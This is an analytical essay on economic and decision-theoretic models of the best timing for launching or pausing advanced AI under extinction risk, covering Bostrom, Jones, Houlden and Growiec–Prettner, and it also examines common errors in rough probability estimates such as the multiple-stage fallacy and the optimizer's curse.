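If medicine could extend life without superintelligence, people would lose much less by waiting. Suppose new treatments doubled average remaining life to 80 years. If the initial risk were 50% and fell by 10% a year, the best wait would rise from 9.4 years to 15.3, and the risk at launch would fall from 19% to 10%.

Bostrom models a more extreme case, in which the death rate drops to 1 in 1,400 a year as soon as AGI exists but before anyone deploys it. If AGI were available now with a 50% risk, the best pause would rise from 1.3 years to 6.3 at a discount rate of 3%, and to 14.9 at 1.5%. He writes that even if the treatments didn't exist yet, it might make sense to wait 50 years for safer AI if people knew that ageing would slow by 90% within five years.

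Commenters complained that he never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, even though it could greatly change the answer. The criticism is fair, because the main tables in effect give it no chance. He replied that progress against ageing has been slow but AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which is a further reason to pause late. He also thinks there is a decent chance that cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them, already preserves them well enough, though hardly anyone uses it.

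### From a best date to a policy

Bostrom tells readers not to fixate on the numbers and concludes that the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. No one can simply choose a launch date, and attempts to delay AI could backfire. A pause might come too early and discredit later ones, drive development into secret or military projects, or become permanent. People could also keep postponing the launch each time the date approached.

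He worries least about a leading developer using its lead to take extra precautions, because that pause ends when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium could last longer than it should, and a strictly enforced worldwide ban would stop development everywhere. His support for speed also depends on how dangerous life is without superintelligence. He wrote in the comments that if people could somehow become safe individually and collectively, a much slower and more cautious pace would be better on the person-affecting view.

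## Economic welfare: growth set against extinction risk

Most of the benefit in Bostrom's calculation comes from centuries of extra life. Economists more often ask how much risk faster growth would be worth. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (a 2023 working paper, published in a journal in 2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones supposes that AI raises growth in consumption per person from 2% to 10% a year but might kill everyone.

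### A ceiling on the value of consumption

Jones measures the value of a year of life with a standard utility function:

u(c) = ū + c^(1 − γ) ÷ (1 − γ), or ū + ln c when γ = 1

Here c is consumption per person, with today's American average set to 1. The curvature γ determines how fast the benefit of extra consumption shrinks. Death has a utility of 0, and the constant ū makes life better than death.

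Jones sets ū using the value of a statistical life, which economists infer from what people pay for small reductions in risk. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. American policymakers use roughly that figure. Spread over the remaining 40 years of a 40-year-old's life, it is $250,000 per year, or about six times average consumption of $40,000. A year at today's consumption therefore has a utility of 6, so ū must be 6 for logarithmic utility, 7 for a curvature of 2 and 6.5 for a curvature of 3.

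| Consumption, as a multiple of today's | Utility, logarithmic | Utility, curvature 2 | Utility, curvature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 6.69 | 6.50 | 6.38 |
| 10 | 8.30 | 6.90 | 6.50 |
| 55 | 10.01 | 6.98 | 6.50 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 7 | 6.5 |

With a curvature of 2, utility is 7 − 1 ÷ c. As consumption c grows, 1 ÷ c shrinks towards zero, so utility can never exceed 7, and the average American already has 86% of that maximum. Logarithmic utility has no maximum, because every doubling of consumption adds another 0.69, however rich people already are.

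Suppose AI either kills everyone, with probability p, or permanently raises consumption from 1 to c. The gamble is worth taking when (1 − p) × u(c) exceeds 6, the utility of current consumption. For a 55-fold increase, the break-even risk is 40% with logarithmic utility (a curvature of 1), 14% with a curvature of 2 and 8% with a curvature of 3. If AI made consumption unlimited, the break-even risks for curvatures of 2 and 3 would hardly change, but with logarithmic utility any risk below 100% would be acceptable. Jones finds that implication unappealing, and many economists prefer a curvature above 1.

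### How much risk growth can justify

In his simpler model, an imaginary planner who maximises everyone's welfare decides how long to run the AI. Each year of running it brings growth of g and an extinction risk of δ. One more year costs δ × u(c) in expected utility and adds g × c × u′(c), so the planner should stop when

u(c) ÷ (c × u′(c)) = g ÷ δ

The left-hand side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. It starts at 6 and rises as people get richer. With 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk, the planner stops when this value reaches 10.

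- With logarithmic utility, the left-hand side is 6 + ln c, so ln c must reach 4. That means 40 years of growth, a 55-fold rise in consumption and a total extinction risk of 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33%.
- With a curvature of 2, it is 7c − 1, so c only has to reach 1.57. That takes 4.5 years and carries a risk of 4%.
- With a curvature of 3, the planner stops after 2.4 years, at a risk of 2%.

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, g ÷ δ is 5, which is below today's value of 6, so the planner never starts, even with logarithmic utility. With 10% growth, the highest yearly risk at which any of these planners would start is 10 ÷ 6, or about 1.7%.

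People may differ in the curvature of their utility functions, and so in how much risk they will accept. In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?* (2024), an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, Jones warns that the entrepreneurs who design AI may tolerate more risk than the average person.

Jones also has a fuller model in which growth takes time, all the extinction risk comes at launch, and the planner either launches AI permanently or never does. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. Discounting, after allowing for births, takes off another 1% a year, so the effective discount rate r is 2%. With a curvature of 2, welfare is then

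7 ÷ r − 1 ÷ (r + g)

This gives 350 − 25 = 325 without AI and 350 − 8.3 = 341.7 with it. The break-even risk is 1 − 325 ÷ 341.7, or 4.9%. The table shows the break-even risk for other cases. The last column applies the same formula to an AI that halves mortality but leaves growth at 2%.

| Curvature | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption at once | 10% growth and half the mortality | Half the mortality only |
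|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 93% | 57% | 28% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 26% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 25% |

Unless utility is close to logarithmic, the prospect of longer lives justifies nearly all of the extinction risk worth taking. Cutting mortality from 1% to 0.5% lowers the effective discount rate from 2% to 1.5%, which can raise the value of the future by a third. Extra years of life still add value when consumption is so high that more of it adds almost none. The economic argument for accepting a 25% risk is therefore mostly Bostrom's medical argument, and it also weakens if medicine could extend life without superintelligence.

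Medical gains raise the acceptable risk more when the planner cares more about the future. Jones lowers the effective discount rate to 0.55% without the medical gains and 0.05% with them. For a curvature of 2 and unlimited consumption, the acceptable risk falls to 3% if mortality stays the same but rises to 91% if it halves. This is partly because births stay fixed, so lower mortality makes the population grow, and the planner counts everyone in it. In a simpler example with a stable population, doubling everyone's lifespan would justify a risk of up to 50%.

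Like Bostrom, Jones treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. He acknowledges that many people see extinction as worse, and adopting their view would lower all these figures.

The utility function also fits poor people badly. With a curvature of 2, utility falls to zero when consumption is about $5,700 a year, a seventh of the American average, and with a curvature of 3, it does so at about $11,000. Many people live on less and plainly value their lives. Jones expects people in poor countries to accept more risk for higher incomes, which is plausible. But a function fitted to the average American can't be used to estimate how much more.

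### Growth without AI and time for safety

In Jones's simpler model, consumption stops growing when the AI stops. Houlden (2024), in an extension of *The AI Dilemma* for the EA Forum, assumes that consumption grows by 2% a year without AI. If utility is almost logarithmic, consumption grows by 10% a year with AI, and the yearly extinction risk is 1%, this change shortens the optimal time to keep the AI running from 37 years to 15 and lowers the total risk from 31% to 14%. If the curvature of utility is 2, the planner would never start the AI at a discount rate below about 7%.

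Houlden then adds a pause for safety research. Launching the AI would bring 30% growth and a 1% yearly risk, but a six-month pause would lower that risk to 0.95% or 0.90%. Depending on the curvature and the discount rate, the effect of the pause on welfare ranges from a loss of around 0.4% to a gain of 3.27%. Losses occur because the pause delays the growth.

The planner can also choose how long to pause. If the yearly risk falls by about 10% for every year of waiting, it reaches 0.6% after five years and 0.27% after 13. Houlden first reported that a pause was worthwhile only if safety progress was quite fast and either curvature or the discount rate was low. In August 2025, Houlden issued a correction because the code had found local optima instead of the best pause overall. With new code, pausing was worthwhile in more cases.

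Redoing the calculation with a curvature of 2 and a 2% discount rate gives a best pause of about 15 years. Compared with never launching, launching immediately makes the future 1.2% more valuable, and launching after the pause makes it 2.2% more valuable. High curvature favours waiting here because people whose welfare is already near its ceiling lose little by getting rich later.

### A much lower limit on risk

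Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, consider several ways in which AI could cause extinction. They ask whether AI that can do all economically valuable work arrives (p₁), whether it takes over the main decisions in society (p₂), and whether its goals are harmful from the start (p₃). If they are not, the AI might still fail to correct its goals when circumstances change (p₄). The probability of doom is

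p₁ × p₂ × p₃ + p₁ × p₂ × (1 − p₃) × p₄

If all four probabilities are 50%, the result is 12.5% + 6.25%, or about 19%. An AI takeover can be benign in this model. Growiec and Prettner think explosive growth requires a takeover, because slow human decisions would otherwise hold the economy back.

The paper calculates how much extinction risk a planner should accept, rather than predicting the probability of extinction. In the baseline, the curvature of utility is 1.5, the discount rate is 3%, and AI raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year. The planner accepts at most a 0.28% risk of immediate extinction. (One passage in the paper misprints this as 0.0028%.) Raising growth to 40% increases the limit only to 0.30%, while switching to logarithmic utility increases it to 45%.

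The planner would also accept certain extinction if it came at least 196 years after the takeover. This is the same result, because at a 3% discount rate everything after year 196 makes up e^(−0.03 × 196), or 0.28%, of the value of an endless future. If the danger instead kept rising with consumption, the planner would never build the AI.

A limit of 0.28% is surprisingly low, because Jones gets 4.9% with a higher curvature, which should make people more cautious. The difference comes mainly from how good life already is. With a curvature of 1.5, utility in Growiec and Prettner's model is

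u(C) = 2 × (1 − 1 ÷ √C)

where C is consumption as a multiple of the level at which life is no better than death. Their results imply that C is about 47,000 today. That may come from measuring annual consumption in dollars against a subsistence level of one dollar. It puts people at 99.5% of the maximum utility before AI arrives, so even unlimited wealth could add only 0.5%. It also makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, or over $17 million for an average American, compared with six years of consumption in Jones's calibration.

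Setting C to 16 would match Jones's value of life. The future would then be worth 53.8 without AI and 63.9 with safe AI, so the planner would accept an immediate risk of 1 − 53.8 ÷ 63.9, or 16%. The planner would also accept certain extinction after about 63 years instead of 196. The 0.28% limit therefore depends heavily on an assumption about what makes life worth living, which the paper discusses much less than curvature, growth or the discount rate.

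Growiec and Prettner also estimate that, if AI were coming anyway, the planner would give up to 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. This figure uses logarithmic utility, so it belongs to a different case from the 0.28%. A safe future is worth about 692 units in this version, so a 10% risk of extinction lowers expected welfare by 69.2 units. Cutting consumption to a fraction k of its level in every year lowers welfare by −ln k ÷ 0.03, which equals 69.2 when k is about 0.125.

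The sacrifice is less extreme than it sounds, because with consumption growing by 30% a year, people who gave up 87.5% of it would be back at today's level in about seven years. The result is also fairly robust, since the planner would still give up 80% with Jones's value of life. But these figures are for removing the risk completely, and Growiec and Prettner don't estimate how much risk a given amount of money would remove.

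### The value of removing a 1% risk

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, takes up that question. He begins with a short calculation for the United States. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth

$10,000,000 × 0.01 = $100,000 per person

American GDP per person is about $85,000, so this $100,000 is 118% of a year's output per person. If the danger comes in 20 years, the country can spread the cost over that time and pay $5,000 per person a year, or 6% of GDP. With ten years it would have to pay 12% a year, and with five years 24%. For comparison, Jones notes that the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP to limit Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%.

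These percentages are upper limits, since spending may remove only part of the risk. In his model, total spending equal to Y years of GDP leaves a risk of

δ₀ × [1 − φ + φ × (1 − ξ)^Y]

The initial risk is δ₀, the share of it that unlimited spending could remove is φ, and the fraction of that share that spending one year's GDP would remove is ξ. The baseline sets the risk at 1% and both φ and ξ at 50%, so spending a year's GDP would lower the risk to 0.75%. It also assumes that the risk comes after ten years and that people discount the future by 1% a year, and it gives no weight to future generations.

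With these inputs, Jones finds that the best choice is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. He then runs a Monte Carlo simulation with 10 million sets of inputs. Every value within these ranges is equally likely:

| Input | Range |
|---|---|
| Initial risk | 0–2% |
| Share of the risk that money could remove | 0–100% |
| Fraction of that share removed by one year of GDP | 0–99% |
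| Value of a life | $5–15 million |
| Years until the risk comes | 5–20 |

The best spending level averages 8.1% of GDP a year across the simulations. It is zero in 33% of them and at least 1% in 65%. If the initial risk can be as high as 10%, the average rises to 20.7%.

### Why the simulated average is lower

The average of 8.1% is about half the baseline result of 15.8%, although most baseline inputs are at or near the middle of their ranges. Unlike Taylor and MacAskill's estimate, the best level of spending isn't a simple product of its inputs. It can't fall below zero, and it rises more slowly as the risk increases.

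For example, the best level of spending is 0% of GDP if there is no risk, 15.8% if the risk is 1%, and 23.2% if it is 2%. The average for the lowest and highest risks is 11.6%, well below the 15.8% for the average risk of 1%. This effect is even stronger for effectiveness. The best level is 7.2% if spending a year's GDP would remove 20% of the removable risk, because money achieves little, and 12.5% if it would remove 80%, because less money is enough. Both are below the 15.8% for an effectiveness of 50%.

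### An inconsistency in the model

The baseline result conflicts with the short calculation. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person and removes a third of the risk. But by the short calculation, removing the whole risk is worth only $100,000.

The cause seems to be mismatched units in the March 2025 version of the paper. When Jones calculates the effect of spending, he treats a year of GDP as a tenth of the economy's output over the ten-year period. When he calculates the benefit, he values a life at 180 years of consumption, although consistent units would make it 18 ten-year periods. The model therefore counts ten years of results from the spending but only one year of its cost.

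With consistent units, the best choice at the baseline is to spend nothing. Spending one year of GDP costs $85,000 per person and cuts the risk by 0.25 percentage points, which is worth at most $25,000. By a rough calculation, spending nothing would also be best in more than four-fifths of the simulated cases.

Large spending is still justified if the risk is higher. For a danger ten years away, Jones's percentages become correct when the risk is ten times as large: the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP for a 10% risk and 8.3% for a 5% risk. AI researchers' median estimates, which Jones also cites, are in that range. Counting future people also raises the best level. If they are as numerous as people alive today and each of their lives is worth twice as much as an average remaining life, the best level for a 1% risk is about 2.7% of GDP.

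The correction also changes how spending depends on the date:

| Years until the risk comes | Published model, 1% risk | Consistent units, 10% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16.9% of GDP a year | 28% |
| 10 | 15.8% | 16% |
| 20 | 10.2% | 6% |

With consistent units, the amount a country should spend each year falls steeply as the date of the danger gets later, much as in the short calculation. If the danger comes in five years, the country should spend almost five times as much each year as if it comes in 20. A later date spreads the cost over more years, and people will be older by then, with fewer years of life to lose.

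### The price of a life and the effect of spending

The $10 million figure describes what people pay to avoid small risks, usually with a small part of their income. It can't be applied to everyone at once if the danger is near. At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk is worth $100,000 per person, or about 1.8 years of average consumption, and a country can't give up that much within a single year.

Jones's curvature of 2 gives a more realistic limit. Giving up a share s of one year's consumption then lowers utility by s ÷ (1 − s), measured in years of today's consumption. Setting this loss equal to 1.8 gives a maximum sacrifice of 64% of the year's consumption, instead of 180%. Spread over 20 years, the limit is 8.3% of consumption a year, close to the 9% from simple division. The standard price of a life is therefore a reasonable guide when people can spread the cost over decades, but it greatly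 overstates what they could pay in a year or two.

The effect of spending is far less certain, because nobody has measured it. In Jones's formula, the first dollar is only moderately more effective than later ones. At the baseline, spending 0.1% of GDP a year for ten years would remove less than 1% of the removable risk. The United States would spend about $27 billion a year at that rate, based on the GDP implied by Growiec and Prettner's figures. They cite an estimate that the world spent only about $50 million on reducing catastrophic AI risk in 2020, so an increase this large might achieve much more than the formula implies.

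If the spending removed a tenth of a 1% risk, the benefit would be $10,000 per person, against a cost of about $850 per person over ten years. Spending hundreds of times the 2020 budget would then be justified, whereas at the baseline a 1% risk justifies no spending.

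## Errors that rough estimates share

Better evidence about what safety spending achieves would improve Jones's estimate. But even with careful inputs, estimators can go wrong in how they divide up an outcome, which outcomes they leave out and what they do with the answer.

### Long chains of factors

Suppose a good future requires five conditions, and an estimator sets the probability of each at 80% of its true value. The product of the five estimates is then 0.8⁵, or about 33%, of the true probability. Random errors in the estimates would partly cancel, but consistent caution makes all five too low.

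Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. He uses the example of the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him at most a 50% chance at each, and so about 2% overall. By late March Trump had passed four stages. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets gave Trump 75%. According to *Multiple-Stage Fallacy*, an article on the idea, people who imagine the early stages succeeding don't revise their view of the later ones enough, and they avoid probabilities close to 0 or 100%. They also treat optional stages as necessary. Silver's sixth stage, a contested convention, never took place because Trump won so many delegates.

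The same dispute arose over a 2021 report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%. Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky, replied in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* that people who try to look reasonably uncertain about each of n steps will end up near 1 in 2ⁿ. That is 1.6% for the six-step version of Carlsmith's argument and 12.5% for the three-step version, and Carlsmith's 5% lies between them. Soares's own numbers for the three steps were 85%, 95% and 95%, which give 77%. With all six steps, he got 69%, so the extra steps lowered the answer even for someone watching for the effect. But that eight-point drop is small compared with the gap between 77% and 5%, most of which comes from real disagreement about AI.

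Carlsmith answered that some claims do require several separate things to happen. Someone estimating the chance that a man will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats him should multiply the probabilities of those events. Carlsmith thought the estimator should work out how many separate uncertainties a claim contains, and three seemed close to the minimum for this claim: people must build such AI, aligning it must be hard, and they must fail to align it.

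Soares also suggested checking an estimate by splitting the opposite outcome into conditions. For example, survival might require at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research culture. Probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% would then give a 22.5% chance of survival. Carlsmith objected that humanity might survive even if not all three conditions held. If it had a 40% chance in those cases, the total would be 0.225 + 0.775 × 0.4, or 53.5%.

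Splitting introduces no error by itself, because the probability of A and B always equals the probability of A times the probability of B given A. The difficulty is in judging the second number. Max Harms, an alignment researcher, criticises a recent estimate by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, who multiplied five probabilities to get the risk that misaligned AI kills or disempowers humanity:

0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 2.6%

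The first 0.3 is the chance that ordinary training fails to align AI, and the second is the chance that more sophisticated methods then fail too. The blogger said he had assumed the earlier failures at each step, but Harms doubts that saying so is enough.

Suppose, for example, that alignment is hard in a quarter of possible worlds, where each method fails 90% of the time, and easy in the rest, where each fails 10% of the time. Each method then fails 30% of the time overall. If the failures were independent, both methods would fail 9% of the time, but they both fail 21% of the time because the failure of the first suggests that the problem is hard. Replacing 0.3 × 0.3 with 21% raises the blogger's total from 2.6% to 6%. Carlsmith recommends making such a common cause a separate premise. The estimator can then calculate the result for hard and easy worlds separately and take the weighted average.

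Taylor and MacAskill multiply the conditions for a good outcome, so the same habits would make their estimates of the future too low. The effect is limited, because Taylor can't have set her 96% chance of avoiding other catastrophes at 80% of the true figure, which would then be 120%. Her inputs for values and reflection could each be that far off, and correcting both would raise her 2035 estimate from 0.275 to 0.43. The same correction would raise MacAskill's from 0.068 to 0.106. If the error is proportionally the same at every date, the ratios between dates don't change.

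### Missing branches

A chain also leaves out every outcome that doesn't pass through its steps. The 2.6% above covers only misaligned AI, and Bentham's Bulldog separately put the risk from human misuse of AI at 8%. If the two don't overlap, the total is 10.6%, about four times the first figure. Harms adds that humans could lose power gradually through economic competition, without any AI seizing it. Carlsmith accepted that his figure was a lower bound, but he doubted that the scenarios he had left out accounted for most of the risk.

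Listing more routes to a disaster can make its estimated probability too high, as *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* warns. If six routes each have a 10% chance and no two can happen together, the total is 60%. If they are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47%. If all six depend on the same unlikely event, that chance may be barely above 10%.

Forethought assumes that no value survives an AI takeover, which may be the most important omission when comparing dates. Any value that does survive reduces the gain from preventing a takeover by the same amount. The table uses MacAskill's published values, 0.044 for 2027 and 0.068 for 2035, to show how many times larger the achievable risk reduction must be in 2027 than in 2035 for work on the two scenarios to do equal good.

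| Value of a future under AI takeover | Gain in 2027 | Gain in 2035 | Ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 at both dates | 0.044 | 0.068 | 1.5 |
| 0.02 at both dates | 0.024 | 0.048 | 2.0 |
| 0.02 in 2027 only | 0.024 | 0.068 | 2.8 |
| 0.02 in 2035 only | 0.044 | 0.048 | 1.1 |

The third row could be right if early AIs, which learn from human writing, would keep more of what people value than later kinds of AI would. With Taylor's higher values, using 0.02 at both dates raises the ratio only from 1.31 to 1.34.

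An estimator can't list every branch, but can add one for the outcomes left out and calculate how probable or valuable that branch would have to be to change the recommendation.

### Picking the highest estimate

Someone who estimates several options and picks the highest tends to overrate the winner, even if each estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that this happens generally when choices are based on noisy estimates. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof. The winner's estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the truly best option, and its true value is no higher than that option's. The winner is therefore overestimated by at least as much as the best option, whose error averages zero.

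The bias grows with the number of options. If all the options are equally good and the errors are independent and normally distributed, the option with the highest estimate is overestimated by an average of 0.56 standard deviations with two options, 0.85 with three and 1.54 with ten.

Suppose that AI in 2027, 2035 and 2045 would lead to equally good futures, and that the logarithm of each estimate has an error of 0.3. The winner's logarithm is then too high by 0.85 × 0.3 = 0.25 on average, so the winner looks about 29% better than it is. The second-placed date has no error on average, and the last is 0.25 too low. Chance alone would therefore produce the leads in the first column:

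| | Chance alone | Taylor | MacAskill |
|---|---|---|---|
| First place over second | 29% | 31% | 56% |
| First place over third | 66% | 75% | 62% |

The leads between dates in Taylor's estimates, recalculated from her inputs, are almost exactly what three equally good dates would produce. If the dates were equally good, chance would produce a lead over second place at least as large as Taylor's about 39% of the time, and one at least as large as MacAskill's about 17% of the time. Taylor and MacAskill rank the same date first, but two people choosing at random among three dates would agree a third of the time.

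Earlier we assumed an error of 0.2 in each factor's log ratio, which implies an error of about 0.28 for each date, close to the 0.3 used here. The 0.3 includes only errors that differ between dates, because shared errors cancel when dates are compared.

The optimizer's curse weakens when the options differ more in true value. If each date's future were 35% better than the next (a log gap of 0.3), the estimator would pick the best date 73% of the time and overestimate the value of its pick by about 18%. These figures come from Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007), which fixed a simulation error that had made the bias in this case look less than half as large.

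Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, describe the same bias in companies that use a single online experiment both to choose a product change and to measure its effect. One remedy is to choose with one set of estimates and measure with another. A reader could use Taylor's numbers to choose 2035 and MacAskill's to measure its lead over 2027, which would then be 56%. This would remove the bias only if the errors in the two sets were independent, which they aren't. The other remedy is to adjust each estimate towards what one would have expected without it.

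### Weak evidence for large claims

GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011), by the charity evaluator's co-founder Holden Karnofsky, made the general case for doing this. Karnofsky objected to donors multiplying several guesses and treating the product as the expected value. He pointed out that a restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars is probably worse than one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. The beer-rating site BeerAdvocate adjusts for the number of reviews by adding ten imaginary reviews at the site's average, which was then 3.66. By that rule, the first restaurant scores (3 × 5 + 10 × 3.66) ÷ 13 = 3.97 and the second scores 4.70.

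For estimates without reviews to count, Karnofsky used two normal distributions. The first is the prior, which describes how good such options usually are and has mean m and standard deviation s. The second describes the estimate x, whose error has standard deviation e. The adjusted estimate weights each by the inverse of its variance:

adjusted estimate = (m ÷ s² + x ÷ e²) ÷ (1 ÷ s² + 1 ÷ e²)

Suppose a reader's prior is that 2027 and 2035 are equally good, give or take 0.3 in the logarithm. Taylor's estimate favors 2035 by 31%, or 0.268 in the logarithm, with an error of 0.4 on the earlier assumptions. Her estimate then gets a weight of 0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.16) = 36%, which reduces the advantage to 0.096, or about 10%. The same adjustment reduces MacAskill's from 56% to 17%. If their errors were independent, averaging the two estimates before adjusting would give 21%, because two independent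 estimates that agree deserve more weight than either one alone.

Karnofsky shows that an extravagant claim can be worth less than a modest one after adjustment toward a prior. If the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and someone claims a value of X with an error that is also X, the adjusted value is X ÷ (X² + 1). A claim of 1 is then worth 0.5, a claim of 10 about 0.1, and a claim of 1,000 only 0.001. Donors who multiply a wild estimate by 0.01% to be safe would still give any amount if the claim were large enough. Karnofsky thinks such improvised discounts are far too small.

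Toby Ord agreed in the comments that people should adjust estimates, but disputed the normal prior. A normal distribution treats values far from its mean as practically impossible, and the value of charitable work varies much more widely than that. Suppose instead that the prior and the error are normal on a logarithmic scale, each with a standard deviation of a factor of ten. A claim of 1,000 then has an adjusted median of about 32, and a claim of a million has one of 1,000, so larger claims are still worth more. A prior that nobody can measure therefore determines whether a reader should almost ignore a future of a billion years or merely discount it.

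The width of the prior matters too. Another commenter, David Barry, took an estimate of $100 per life saved and assumed it came from the top 5% of similar charities. A typical charity would then save a life for about $4,500 if the middle 95% of those charities differed in cost-effectiveness by a factor of 10,000, but for about $260 if they differed by a factor of 10.

*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) explains that a wrong prior also leaves some of the optimizer's curse in place. If the three dates are equally good but a reader's prior allows differences of 0.3, as large as the error, the formula only halves the top-ranked date's overestimate in the logarithm, and that date still looks about 14% too good.

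Karnofsky doubted that people can usually write down a reasonable prior, and preferred to rely on intuition and open discussion. Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, had worked out the mathematics for him. In a comment, Amodei defended expected value as a goal but argued that explicit calculations usually mislead because they are too hard to do well. That is a good reason not to rely on a formula alone. But intuition about the value of the next billion years has had no feedback either, so it may not be a better guide.

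### When the model itself is wrong

Pulling an estimate towards a prior requires a guess at its error, and estimators usually make that guess from inside their own model. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. If X is a catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

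Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand risk in that case, the overall risk is just over one in a million, nearly all of it from the possibility of a flaw. No argument is reliable enough to justify a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰, yet *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports a physicist's remark that the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider was that small.

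To judge P(A), Ord and colleagues consider whether the background theory and the model built on it are adequate, and whether the calculations are correct. Calculation errors are common. About 11% of statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* were flawed. Estimates of the future seem no better. There were mistakes in Taylor's product for 2045, one of the waits in Bostrom's table, Houlden's first search for the best pause, and Jones's units.

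Gan's policy of a year of safety research followed by development on the original schedule offers a test. At the assumed productivity of research, Gan's model gives a 2% risk of catastrophe under the policy and 75% at full speed. Suppose the theory has a 90% chance of being adequate, the model has a 75% chance of being adequate if the theory is, and the calculations have a 90% chance of being correct. The whole argument then has a 61% chance of being sound (0.9 × 0.75 × 0.9). Suppose also that the risk is 30% with or without the policy if the argument is unsound.

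- With the policy, the risk is 0.61 × 0.02 + 0.39 × 0.30 = 13%.
- At full speed, it is 0.61 × 0.75 + 0.39 × 0.30 = 57%.

Correcting for model error raises the policy's remaining risk from 2% to 13% and cuts its benefit from 73 percentage points to 44. The policy is still much better than full speed. The correction matters most to someone who would accept a 2% risk but not a 13% one.

Estimates of the length of the future can be far too low if they average the risk of extinction across models first. Suppose that in one model the risk falls to one in a million per century once humanity is safe, which gives an expected future of a million centuries. If there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong and the lasting risk is 1% per century, the average risk in the first century is about one in 10,000, a hundred times the model's figure. But the expected length falls by only 1%, to about 990,000 centuries,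 because nearly all of it comes from the 99% chance that the model is right. Putting the average risk into the formula for length would give 10,000 centuries, which is about a hundred times too low. Calculating the value under each model before averaging avoids this error.

### When no probability seems defensible

Every remedy so far requires another probability, but some philosophers think it may be impossible to give one for the distant future. On this view, people are clueless because any act changes the long run in countless ways, and nobody has good reason to think the act's effects are better on balance than those of an alternative. A milder position, imprecise probability, represents a person's beliefs with a range of probabilities instead of a single one.

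A range of probabilities may not settle whether the joint pause from 2027 to 2035 is better than no pause. The expected value without a pause was 0.126. With the pause, a future without takeover was worth 0.234, so the pause is better if the chance of avoiding takeover afterwards is above 0.126 ÷ 0.234, or 54%. If the evidence supports only a range from 50% to 75% for that chance, the expected value of the pause is between 0.117 and 0.176, which could be lower or higher than the 0.126 without a pause.

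Different rules for choosing under a range of probabilities lead to different conclusions. A government that compares the worst cases, as in Gan's guarantee, would not pause. One that uses the midpoint, 62.5%, would pause, because that gives 0.146. A third rule permits any option that is best for at least one probability in the range, so it permits both pausing and not pausing.

The usual reply is that governments have to choose anyway. The philosopher Huw Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers had no large statistical trials to draw on when they warned against launching. He argues that risk managers often have only imprecise, contested probabilities based on expert judgment, and must use them whenever doing nothing is one of the options. Allowing AI development to continue is such an option, and its consequences are as hard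 to foresee as those of a pause.

This reply shows that a government can't avoid the decision, but not that it should decide by a single expected value. Ben-Haim's notes describe a method that needs no probabilities. The government sets a minimum acceptable value and picks the option whose estimate could be furthest wrong before it fell below that minimum:

robustness = (estimated value − minimum acceptable value) ÷ typical error

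In this example, the estimate is 0.126 without a pause and 0.164 with one. The typical errors are 0.02 and 0.06, and the second is larger because nobody has tried a pause. An option's robustness is the amount by which its estimate exceeds the minimum acceptable value, divided by its typical error. If the minimum is 0.12, pausing is more robust, at 0.73 against 0.30. If the minimum is 0.10, not pausing is more robust, at 1.30 against 1.07. The advice changes at a minimum of 0.107. The government therefore no longer needs a probability of takeover, but it has to decide how bad a future it would accept and how wrong each estimate might be.

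## How to report the uncertainty of a rough estimate

A government can ask how far wrong an estimate might be only if its authors publish enough to judge that. Many rough estimates circulate as a single phrase, such as "30–50% more valuable". To use such an estimate without being misled, a reader needs to know:

- the milestone and the dates, since "AI by 2035" could refer to automated AI R&D or to superintelligence
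- the unit of value and which outcome counts as zero
- whose judgment each input is, and which inputs are measurements
- a range for the result, and how likely the truth is to lie inside it
- the break-even values of the inputs that matter most
- what the estimate leaves out, and which option the omission favours
- what evidence would change the answer

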